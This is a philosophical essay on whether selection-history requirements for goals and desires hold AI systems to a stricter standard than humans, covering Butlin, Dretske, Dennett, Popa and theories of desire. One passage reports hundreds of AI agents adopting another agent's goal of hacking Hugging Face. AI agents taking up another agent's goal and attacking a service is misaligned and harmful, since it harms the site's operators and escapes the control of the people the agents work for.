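# Whether AI goals are held to a stricter historical standard than human goals

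## What it means to require a selection history for a goal

In the philosophy of mind, an etiological condition requires a state to have a certain kind of causal past in order to count as a goal, a desire or a representation. This past is usually a selection history, in which natural selection or learning from feedback kept or copied something because of its effects. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and a desire is the mental state that sets such an outcome in a person. Philosophers developed the condition mostly with animals and people in mind. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence and conclude that certain machines have no goals, because nothing in their past could have supplied any. Critics call this a double standard, because people believe that a friend wants a coffee without first checking her ancestry or learning record.

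The dispute has a practical side because people already talk about software as having goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that books the wrong flight, where even the agent's operator asks what it was trying to do. The operator can ask this without knowing anything about the agent's training. Many such systems are language agents, which use a language model (a program that produces text) to choose actions over many steps.

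### Functions that come from the past

A heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but the heart's function is to pump, not to make the sound. The etiological theory of functions explains this difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts that pumped well helped their owners survive and reproduce, and the sound was a byproduct. *Rethinking Biological Functions* makes the same point about the pressure waves that a heart sends out. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because selection kept or copied earlier things of its kind for doing it.

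The philosopher Ruth Millikan coined the term "proper function". Karen Neander gave a much-quoted definition for the parts of organisms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reproduces. In paraphrase, an item's proper function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on their genes) and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the item.

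The main reason to define a thing's function by its history is to account for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is faulty because secreting it is still the gland's function. If a thing's function were just something it can do now, a broken part would have no function to fail at. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, rests much of the case for a historical definition on malfunctioning items like this. The chief rival is the systemic theory, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some activity of the larger system. Some of its defenders reply that biology can manage without a strict notion of malfunction, and others that malfunctioning is just being statistically unusual.

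Not every causal history gives a thing a goal. The philosopher Larry Wright first proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so Wright's analysis implies that letting the current through is the grip's function. Wright conceded the case, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes. Later theorists tend to list the processes that count. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose account *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up, lists three: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning based on feedback. Including learning matters here because machines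 have no biological ancestors, but many learn from feedback.

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on functions, usually functions fixed by selection history. Its attraction is again that it allows for error. Joan glimpses a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a belief represented whatever causes it, hers would be that there is a cat or a small fox, and she would be right. If instead the state has the function of carrying information about cats, the fox has triggered it wrongly and she is mistaken. Desires raise a similar problem, because a theory of content has to explain why a desire for chocolate is satisfied by chocolate and not by whatever its owner ends up eating.

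### From functions to goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that goals need a more specific history than functions do. Butlin uses the example of the heart, which has a function and can perform it well or badly but does not pursue anything. To have a goal, on this account, a system must have come to produce its outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, which is an output's value in making later rewards possible.

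Two systems show what this excludes. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by receiving a picture, guessing a label and having its internal settings adjusted towards the right one. Its guess never affected which picture came next, so it had no opportunity to learn to do one thing for the sake of another. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, received the screen and the score. It kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much total reward would follow from action $a$ in state $s$, and after each move it shifted that estimate in the direction of

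$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount on the future. A move that scores nothing but leads somewhere valuable gains in value this way, and over many games the credit passes back along the whole sequence. Butlin counts DQN as having a goal and AlexNet as having none.

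Butlin's copycat example shows how much a system's history matters. Engineers could record what a system like DQN does in every state and train a second system to do the same, using AlexNet's training method. Although the two would behave alike, Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because the copy's own learning was never sensitive to the results of its actions.

### How a language model gets its history

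Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the prediction closer to the actual next word. The procedure repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. As with AlexNet, the model's predictions do not change what it will see next.

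Fine-tuning comes afterwards and often uses feedback on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to estimate which responses people prefer, and its estimates serve as the reward. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of response that receive high rewards.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard training as a form of artificial selection: weight settings that reduce error tend to survive, much as traits that raise fitness do, and so they acquire functions. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training pushes the weights in a chosen direction, but they doubt that this difference matters to the theory, and it is hard to see why it should. Butlin agrees that learning creates functions but denies that pretraining creates goals, for the same reason that ruled out AlexNet.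 *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is more sceptical about representation. It concludes that the states of a merely pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world itself.

The claim that a model "was only trained to predict text" describes pretraining, so it doesn't settle whether a model with further training has goals. Butlin's stated obstacle is the absence of training in which outputs affect later inputs and something evaluates whole sequences. A language agent rewarded for completing tasks with many steps would not obviously face that obstacle.

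### The denial and the charge

The case against machine goals can now be set out as an argument.

1. A state is a goal only if it has a proper function.
2. The machine's state has no proper function.
3. So the machine's state is not a goal.

The argument is valid, so whoever rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Goldstein and Levinstein's view of training gives a reason to doubt (2). *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), which concerns what the internal states of AI systems represent, suggests a way to reject (1). It proposes that these states get their functions from what people design, deploy or use the system to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word, and a component inside it has the function of doing whatever contributes to the answers, even if nobody knows about the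 component. Similarly, the paper argues that the minerals that made Roman concrete last in seawater had a function there, although the builders knew nothing of them. If the same holds for goals, (1) is false as its defenders usually mean it, because a function would not need a selection history.

The charge of a double standard leaves both premises standing and goes after the person who uses them.

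1. The critic of machine goals credits people with desires without their meeting the requirement of a proper function.
2. A requirement from which people are exempt is no reason to deny goals to machines.
3. So the critic must drop the requirement or apply it to both.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in this way against the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only reproduce statistical patterns in text. They read the claim as a demand for the right functional origin, and reply that it overgeneralises, because human thought also involves a lot of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and nobody concludes that humans understand nothing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) further supports this objection, finding that a wide range of accounts of belief and desire allow language agents to have both. If that is right, the critic cannot assume that the requirement is already agreed.

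But the first premise of the charge is ambiguous. It might mean that the critic accepts human desires even though they lack proper functions, or only that the critic has never checked whether they have them. The slogan that nobody checks a friend's history supports only the second, milder accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with water, which people recognise without being experts on its fundamental nature. Teleological theories are likewise meant as theories of the nature of mental states, not of how anyone recognises them. A critic can therefore attribute desires to a friend without checking their selection history and still hold that desires require one.

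### Three uses of history

Whether the charge succeeds therefore depends on what the critic is using history for.

The constitutive use of history is the claim that a system without the right past has no goal, however it behaves. Similarly, a forged banknote could match a real one exactly and still not be legal money, because the central bank did not issue it. Butlin's treatment of the copycat is a constitutive use. Shoppers accept notes without tracing their origin, and people attribute desires without tracing their history, but neither fact refutes the rule about banknotes or Butlin's view. A human desire that clearly lacks the required past, but that the critic still accepts as a desire, would count against that view.

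On the evidential use, a system's past affects how strongly its behaviour supports the conclusion that it has a goal. If a dog sits by the front door, a visitor may assume it wants to go out. If the visitor then learns that the dog gets a biscuit for sitting there, the sitting becomes much weaker evidence, though the dog may still want to go out. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss arguments of this type under the name "superfluity": training explains the behaviour, so there is no need to assume a mind as well. They think this has some force when a model trained on human descriptions of experience reports experiences of its own. They find it much weaker for reasoning, since a model may have come to predict text about reasoning problems by learning to reason. They say anyone who uses the argument must either accept the same reasoning about humans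 or explain why the human case differs. The charge that AI goals are held to a stricter standard usually leaves out the second option, but a difference in history can justify treating two cases differently, as it does when only one of two dogs gets biscuits for sitting by the door.

The verification demand requires that a selection history be shown, not merely exist, before anyone attributes a goal. Similarly, a thirty-year-old buying wine may have to show an identity card even when nobody doubts her age. A critic who made this demand of machines but waived it for people would be open to the simplest form of the double-standard charge, because the critic would be attributing goals to people without checking their histories. Grzankowski and colleagues would resist the demand itself, because they put the burden of proof on those who say that a system's causal history rules out a mind.

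### One goal or the mechanism behind it

A comparison can also go wrong by confusing two kinds of selection history. Goal-level history is selection of one particular goal, while mechanism-level history is selection of the mechanism that forms goals. Suppose a retired teacher becomes interested in medieval bridges and wants to see every one in Portugal. No ancestor of hers left more children by wanting this, and perhaps nothing has yet rewarded her for it, but natural selection did favour the machinery in her brain that forms desires. Most of what adults want probably has mechanism-level history at best.

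Teleosemantics can allow a state to have a function even if that state was never itself selected for. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes the theory as placing a requirement on the mechanism that produces a state, and as also requiring that the state be used in the right way. Millikan also allows derived proper functions, which a new state gets from the function of the mechanism that produced it.

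A language agent's goals are often new in the same way. *Math for AI safety* reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied that goal. Training is unlikely to have rewarded that particular goal, but it may well have shaped a general capacity to take up an outcome described in text and work towards it. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces selection further back, since a training algorithm optimised the model, a human optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the human. The post says a theory of meaning need not include the whole chain. Still, a critic who accepts the teacher's desire because evolution shaped her brain, but rejects the agent's goal because nothing selected that goal in particular, is requiring a selection history for a general mechanism in her case and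 for a single state in the agent's.

### Three tests for a double standard

These distinctions give three questions to put to anyone who denies goals to machines because of their origins.

1. Does the critic use the same rule for people and machines?
2. Does the critic apply it at the same level, so that a particular goal is compared with a particular goal, or a mechanism with a mechanism?
3. Does the critic set the same burden of proof, asking for as much evidence of a suitable past in one case as in the other?

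A "no" to any of these questions needs an explanation, because holding machines to a different rule without a reason is prejudice. Sometimes there is a good explanation. Under the proposal about deployment, for instance, AI systems can get functions in a way that people can't, since nobody designed or deployed people. The stated reason for this difference is that AI systems are artifacts, and whether that reason is good enough is open to argument.

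A rule that applies the same test to every case is not a double standard, even if the verdicts differ. Under Butlin's rule, DQN has a goal but AlexNet, also a machine, does not, and neither does the human heart. Butlin even accepts that Swampman, an imaginary replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would at first lack agency under the rule. A reader who finds that result absurd has a reason to think the rule is wrong, but not that it is stricter for machines.

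## What writers who cite origins against machine minds say about humans

The charge of a double standard would apply most clearly to someone who denies goals to machines because their states lack proper functions, but credits people with goals on easier terms. Published authors who take even the first of these steps are hard to find. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) considers the objection that AI systems cannot have propositional attitudes (states such as believing or wanting that something is so) because they lack some essential ingredient. Chalmers lists consciousness, free will, concepts and understanding as candidates, but not selection history, and thinks that AI systems clearly have goals in some sense, as even thermostats do.

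Origins count against machines in several other texts. Most of these are about whether a machine's words or internal states mean anything, which is a different question from whether it has goals. The few about agency focus on how the system learned or who chose its goal. Some of the writers have a worked-out view of people, and some express none.

### Dretske's learning requirement

The philosopher Fred Dretske came closest to a blanket denial. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin sets out the theory as three conditions that make an output of some type B an action:

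1. Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R state.
3. It learns this partly because R states correlate with E.

Butlin illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and because the red pellets taste good, a connection forms between the visual state and the pecking. The connection formed because the state correlates with red pellets, so Dretske says the state now represents them, and he is willing to call it a belief. The pecking it causes is an action.

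A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold, and that state switches on the heating. But the manufacturer set up the connection, so the thermostat fails the second condition. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, fails it too, because evolution set up the connection. The rule therefore isn't specific to machines, and it ought to exclude some human behaviour as well. Blinking at a puff of air is not an action if evolution alone makes people do it.

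Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or design could establish the same connection as learning, so it is unclear why learning is required. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. Butlin adds that agents should perhaps have some independence from what their designers knew, but admits that a full justification would need more than this.

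Dretske went further in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993). According to Butlin, he held that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in connectionist systems, the forerunners of today's neural networks. The argument seems to need "artificial" to mean something like "put there by a maker". On that reading, it counts against a machine whose programmers wrote in its responses, but not obviously against one that learned them, as the systems now in dispute did.

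A reply, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), questions whether the maker's involvement matters even then. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a new representational state and an existing state becoming representational. An engineer could build in a state that represents nothing when the machine leaves the factory but will predictably come to represent something later. The state would be artificial, yet it would guide the machine's behaviour because of what it represents.

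Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, quotes a passage from *Machines and the mental* (1985) in which Dretske admits to lacking various skills but "nothing that is essential to membership in the society of rational agents". Dretske then says that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. His learning requirement makes this contrast look less like an arbitrary double standard, because people plainly learn, and most computers in 1985 did only what programmers had told them to. He was not exempting people from a check he demanded of machines, since anyone who has watched a child grow up has seen plenty of learning.

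### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett quoted that passage because he thought it revealed a deep division among philosophers. He had suggested a simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc as a coin. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that the case was irrelevant because artifacts have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it is derived when it comes from the people who make or use the thing, as the meaning of an encyclopedia does. Fodor openly proposed a different rule for artifacts and gave a reason for it.

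Dennett introduces his own view with a coin detector built to accept US quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal, and it accepts the first one dropped in. Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection determines whether the machine has correctly detected a quarter-balboa or mistaken it for a US quarter. If the local soft-drink company chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the detection was correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, although that changes as soon as somebody puts the machine to use.

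Dennett then applies the same rule to people. Jones, who knows horses, travels to a planet whose animals look just like horses but are another species. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe that it is a horse, or rightly believe that it is one of the local animals? Fodor, Dretske and others think there must be a fact about what Jones really believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact, any more than there is for the coin detector.

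A philosopher can hold that selection history determines what a machine's states mean and still treat people and machines alike. Dennett does this by giving up something most people believe about their own thoughts. Anyone who keeps that belief needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, and "it's only an artifact" is a weak one without an explanation of what a thing loses by being made by someone.

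### Butlin on learning from consequences

Butlin's complaint about Dretske's theory is that it lets in too many machines. AlexNet, the image classifier, meets all three conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, training connects that pattern to the label "panda", and the connection survives because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

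1. It has come to match at least some of its outputs to particular inputs, and learning was part of the process that brought this about.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

DQN, the Atari-playing program, meets the second condition through temporal-difference learning, its rule for updating the values of moves. A very small game shows how the rule works. The player starts in a corridor and can either pick up a crumb, which scores 1 point and ends the game, or open a door, which scores nothing but leads to a coin. Taking the coin scores 10 points and ends the game.

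Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. After each move, the system calculates the error $R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$ and adds half of that error to its estimate for the move. If the system opens the door and takes the coin three times in a row, the estimates change as follows.

| Game | Error for opening the door | New estimate for the door | Error for taking the coin | New estimate for the coin |
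|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first game the system learns only that the coin is good. In the second, some of the coin's value passes back to the door. The crumb can never be worth more than 1, so from then on the system rates the door above the crumb, even though opening the door has never itself scored a point. With more games the estimate for the door approaches 9. The system comes to open the door to get the coin behind it, which is what Butlin means by sensitivity to instrumental value. AlexNet's training doesn't pass value back in this way, because each correction concerns only the current picture.

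Whether other machines meet the conditions has little to do with how clever they look. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze does useful things in a useful order, but it isn't an agent because it never learned to do them. A system can learn which of several slot machines pays best, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin excludes most such systems too. DQN remains an agent after its engineers switch off learning, because its moves still result from the right sort of process.

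Like AlexNet, purely pretrained language models do not act instrumentally. When such a model writes a paragraph, it receives its own earlier words as input, so it would be useful to choose one word in order to make a later one possible, but pretraining gave the model no chance to learn to do this. Butlin also describes a hypothetical chatbot that could act instrumentally even though it is built on a pretrained model. It predicts how a user will respond to each possible reply, evaluates where the conversation would then stand, and chooses its reply accordingly.

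Butlin (2024), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reports that the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience treats humans and other animals as reinforcement learners. If that view is right, people pass the same test as DQN. The 2022 paper also proposes checking the account against biology. The account would gain support if it classed most animals as agents, but not most other organisms or the parts of organisms.

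Butlin's account describes one kind of standard by which the activity of a whole system can succeed or fail. Butlin calls this just one of the ways in which human activities can have goals, a disclaimer that matters a good deal for the charge. The account is not meant to explain what happens when someone acts with a goal in mind, or to capture the difference between an animal's goal-directed behaviour and its habits.

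The disclaimer applies to machines as well as people. Butlin's conditions don't cover what it consists in for a friend to have a coffee in mind, or for a language model to have one in mind, if one somehow could. Suppose a critic cites Butlin to say that a pretrained model asked to plan a holiday has no goal, then says that the friend does have one because she obviously has a coffee in mind. The critic is applying a double standard that isn't in Butlin's account, by using a demanding historical sense of "goal" for the model and the everyday sense for the friend.

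### Goals that someone else chose

A different worry about origins is that an AI system's goals belong to whoever built it. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and set their own sub-goals, which she calls minimal agency. But she holds that the goals are really those of the people who research, design and approve the system. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health and, when unsure, overestimates the risk of self-harm. Overestimating the risk makes sense if the aim is to encourage people to seek help, and the designers chose that aim. Popa mainly wants to ensure that someone remains responsible when such software fails, and for that purpose it is sensible to ask what the designers wanted.

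Popa objects that other people gave the software its function, which is nearly the opposite of objecting that it lacks a proper function. Human adults, by contrast, can pursue their own goals, and Popa traces the goals of living things to nature and nurture. She deliberately leaves the theory of human agency open.

A nurse may spend her day working towards targets that her hospital set, and the targets can still become her own. If so, something other than their source must make them hers, and Popa needs to say what it is before the comparison with software is fair. There may be a good answer, such as that the nurse could reconsider the targets or quit. But then the relevant difference would be what she can do with the targets, and their source would matter much less.

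Butlin's later paper, *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025), offers roughly this kind of answer for desires. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that Butlin now counts many language agents as agents, particularly those fine-tuned on human preferences or given added memory and reflection. To have desires, on this account, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Sorbonne Université's course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, list some of the processes Butlin has in mind. One set of rewards underlies all of a creature's desires, frustration leads it to revise those that clash, and reflection leads it to endorse some and suppress others.

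The test case is a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. Each character's memory is a set of text files that record what it has observed and what it wants. *AI Wellbeing* treats these characters as good candidates for having desires. On Butlin's view they do not qualify, because the designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect on their memories without revising those goals.

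This is the first author discussed here to deny machines something close to a goal partly because of how they came by it. But the history the machines lack is one that people ordinarily have, not a history of selection for the particular state. The right question, raised in the slides, is whether the conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. If they are only typical, a person could have a real desire that arose in some other way, and it would be unfair to deny that the characters have desires on that ground alone. If they are necessary, the occasional human desire that arose in some other way isn't a real desire either.

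A definition of agency can also include history without counting it against machines in this way. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a model of artificial agents in which an agent's accessible history, adaptive repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals. This requirement does not rule out systems made by people.

### Arguments about intent and meaning

In the best-known attack on language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, meaning no aim of getting something across to someone. They based this partly on the model's history, since its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They say that people do talk with such intents and keep track of what their listeners know and think, but they don't ask where these human intents came from.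 Their core concern, as Millière and Buckner point out, was linguistic meaning.

An intent to communicate is a kind of goal, so this argument comes closer than most to holding AI goals to a stricter historical standard. But it makes only modest use of history, arguing that the model never had an opportunity to learn something, much as one might doubt that a person who has never been near water can swim. It also fits the models of 2021 better than later chatbots, whose training includes feedback from people who read the responses. That feedback may not be enough to produce communicative intent, but it weakens the argument that the model had no opportunity to learn.

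Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the argument a more general form. They argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right intentions, so the models' outputs are meaningless. Neither premise is about selection. A critic who accused them of a double standard would therefore have to show that people can mean things without such intentions. Objecting that they leave human ancestry unchecked would not address their argument.

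*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, relies on selection history to deny that a model's internal states represent the world itself. But it also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned. The abstract states no view about human goals.

Cojocariu (2023) draws the sharpest contrast between people and machines in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (the journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites work from 2026). The article replies to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in which Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have states that are about dogs or rainstorms if training selected those states for keeping track of such things. Fine-tuning may select such states when human raters reward factual accuracy.

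Cojocariu objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining a different kind of case. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so selection ties the detector directly to flies. A language model is selected for linguistic adequacy, meaning that it produces the right words. If its words match the world, that is because the raters know the world, and the model's connection to it depends on theirs.

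Cojocariu holds that people form their own connection between words and things early in life. A child has seen, touched and heard cats before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to something she already knows. Cojocariu insists that the child first encounters cats, then uses the word to label a cat that is present, and only later becomes able to explain what a cat is, whereas a language model starts with the explanations.

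*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) offers the obvious reply that a model's indirect link to things through text is no different from the link people often have to what they talk about. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, for example. But Cojocariu can accept this if the requirement is only that a speaker start from encounters with some things, since everyone who reads about Caesar started that way. The requirement then applies equally to machines and people.

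A harder problem is how anyone could tell whether a speaker is grounded. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. That must hold for adults as much as for chatbots, so the evidence that people are grounded has to come from how they deal with things. A robot that tracks a mouse as closely as a cat does would seem to have some of the same evidence in its favour. Cojocariu would presumably answer that the cat's engagement involves experience and concern, but the argument would then rest mainly on experience, and the history of selection would be secondary.

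### Where the charge finds a target

The charge of a double standard is weakest against the most developed theories, those of Dretske and Butlin. Both require learning, which people do, and both exclude many things other than computers. The charge is stronger against Popa, who relies on a notion of owning a goal without explaining it for the human case. It may be strongest against people who never publish a theory but repeat in conversation that a machine was "only trained" to do something.

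Machines don't face the stricter standard everywhere. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than those applied to humans. An engineer may call a program an agent because it books flights, though that usage is no evidence that the program has desires.

| Author | What the author denies to machines | Role of history | View of humans |
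|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Genuine intelligence, if artificial | Requires individual learning | People lack nothing essential to rational agency |
| Dennett | Meaning independent of selection and use | Selection for a use settles what a state means | The same rule applies |
| Butlin, 2022 | Goals, for AlexNet and purely pretrained models | Requires learning sensitive to instrumental value | Does not define having a goal in mind |
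| Butlin, 2025 | Desires, for most language agents | Requires learning that yields a coherent set of goals | Human desires are the model for the conditions |
| Popa | Goals of their own | Designers set the goals | Adults pursue their own goals; theory left open |
| Bender and colleagues | Communicative intent | Training data included no sharing of thoughts with a listener | Speakers have such intents |
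| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Representation of the world itself | Selection history helps fix what states represent | None in the abstract |
| Cojocariu | Grounding | Selection was for linguistic adequacy | Children gain grounding through encounters |

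## What theories of desire require of a human being

Anyone who denies that a machine has desires because nothing selected them relies on some view of what a desire is. The critics reply that hardly any view of human desire mentions selection. This is easy enough to check, because philosophers have often defined desire in a single line.

Suppose a woman who has never cared about trains begins, at fifty, to want old railway timetables. She doesn't plan to sell them, and the trains they list stopped running decades ago. Natural selection can't have favoured this desire in particular, any more than it favoured the retired teacher's interest in medieval bridges. Yet no one who knew her would doubt that she wants the timetables.

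The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from what usually accompanies a desire. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge that tea would be a good idea. Theories of desire differ mainly over which of these effects are essential. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, counts three main answers among philosophers who want their theory to fit with natural science: that desires lead to action, that they involve pleasure, and that they make a certain kind of learning possible. None of these answers concerns where a desire came from.

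### Acting on a desire

The most widely held theory defines desire in terms of action. In the simplest version, a creature desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring that thing about. This is too broad, because someone with a stutter is disposed to stutter without wanting to. Michael Smith and others therefore add belief to the definition. In their version, a creature desires an outcome if, other things being equal, it tends to do whatever it believes will probably produce that outcome.

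The timetable collector easily meets this requirement. She goes through the boxes at a jumble sale because she thinks there may be timetables at the bottom. If she came to believe that her cousin had some in the attic, she would find a reason to visit. She still has this disposition when she is asleep or short of money. Whether she has it now doesn't depend on what she was like at forty-nine or what made her a collector. A neighbour could discover the desire by watching her, but it exists whether or not anyone watches.

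The philosopher Dennis Stampe described an apparent counterexample to this theory. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Other philosophers object that judging something good or obligatory can move a person to act without any desire for it.

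### Making sense of a person

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Dennett hold that a creature has a desire if attributing it, together with suitable beliefs, makes good sense of the creature's behaviour as a whole. They do not single out one effect as essential to desire. The earlier version of *AI Wellbeing* quotes Dennett's view that a system whose behaviour one can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view the collector wants timetables, because attributing that desire makes sense of how the collector spends Saturdays, which would otherwise be baffling.

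On interpretationist theories such as Dennett's and Davidson's, a person has a desire if her behaviour would support attributing it to her, whether or not anyone tries to interpret her. Dennett appeals to selection to settle exactly what a state means, as in his example of a coin detector moved to Panama, but his test for whether someone has beliefs and desires at all is how well attributing them predicts her behaviour. Davidson came to think that a person's past encounters with things help determine what her thoughts are about. This is a requirement about her past, but it doesn't require anything to have selected her desire.

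David Lewis's functionalism also considers a state's features together. He proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone accepts about the mind and identifying each mental state with whatever inner state plays the role they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sample platitudes about desire include that creatures tend to notice information that bears on what they want, and that they tend to want what they need to survive and reproduce. The one about survival comes closest to a claim about evolution, and her desire for old timetables doesn't fit it at all. But a desire only has to fit enough of the platitudes, and hers fits most of the others.

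### A state inside the head

Representationalists hold that a desire is an inner state with the right content and the right effects. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quote three conditions that Fodor set for a psychological theory to count as one about beliefs and desires. In paraphrase, the theory must describe states of which the following is true:

1. They have content, so that the world can match them or fail to.
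2. They cause things.
3. The generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of them.

On this view, some state of the collector's brain represents her owning a 1936 timetable. It combines with her beliefs in the usual way, so if she wants first pick and believes the sale opens at seven, she sets her alarm for six. Nobody has examined her brain to find this state, and Fodor's conditions don't require anyone to.

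Fodor's three conditions don't mention the past either, but the condition about content doesn't explain what makes the state in the collector's brain about timetables and not about old paper in general. Fodor's own answer, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, appeals to the way causes depend on one another. A modern reprint may make the collector think "timetable", but only because real timetables do, and the dependence doesn't run the other way. This answer doesn't involve selection. However, a philosopher who preferred Millikan's account of content could accept all three conditions and still conclude that the desire needs a history, because the selection requirement would come from the theory of content and not from the definition of desire.

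### Pleasure, goodness and attention

According to the pleasure theory, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it and displeasure when one seems not to. A collector who wants an original, for example, is pleased as she opens a parcel that seems to contain it and displeased when she notices the word "facsimile". Galen Strawson supports this theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have never been able to act. They would still seem to want whatever would please them, and so might real people who have lost their dispositions to act through injury. Critics reply that pleasure is normally the result of getting what one wants, and that a result can't be the same thing as its cause.

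Other philosophers connect desire with the good. The simplest proposal is that to want something is to believe it is good, but people often want things they believe to be worthless. Stampe and Graham Oddie say instead that the thing *appears* good to the person who wants it, which is possible even if she believes it isn't. The collector may believe that old timetables are a waste of money while a box of them looks wonderful to her. One difficulty is that rats apparently want to get away from cats but seem unlikely to represent anything as good.

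T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that a person has when the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and her attention keeps returning to apparent reasons to have it. For example, when a character in a detective novel catches the 4.50, a timetable collector starts thinking how useful it would be to own that year's timetable. Scanlon treats this pattern of attention as sufficient for a desire, but not necessary, and a desire she rarely thinks about would need a different description.

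On all of these accounts, whether the collector has the desire doesn't depend on how she came to feel, see or notice things this way. She can often tell by introspection that she has it, but she can have it without anyone, including her, establishing that she does.

### A theory about learning

Timothy Schroeder's own theory looks more likely to require a particular past. On his account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process that makes whatever led to a reward more likely to happen again. Suppose a dealer tells the collector that he has put a timetable aside for her. Her brain represents the news, and her reward system releases dopamine as a learning signal. The signal strengthens the habits that led to the news, such as calling on that dealer. On this theory, she desires timetables because representations of getting them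 have this effect.

In Schroeder's definition, the learning comes after the desire. A desire that appeared overnight, without any cause, would count as soon as it could drive learning. Butlin's requirement is almost the reverse. Under it, DQN, the Atari-playing program, remains an agent after its engineers switch learning off. Schroeder's condition would count against DQN at that point, because nothing the program represents could drive further learning.

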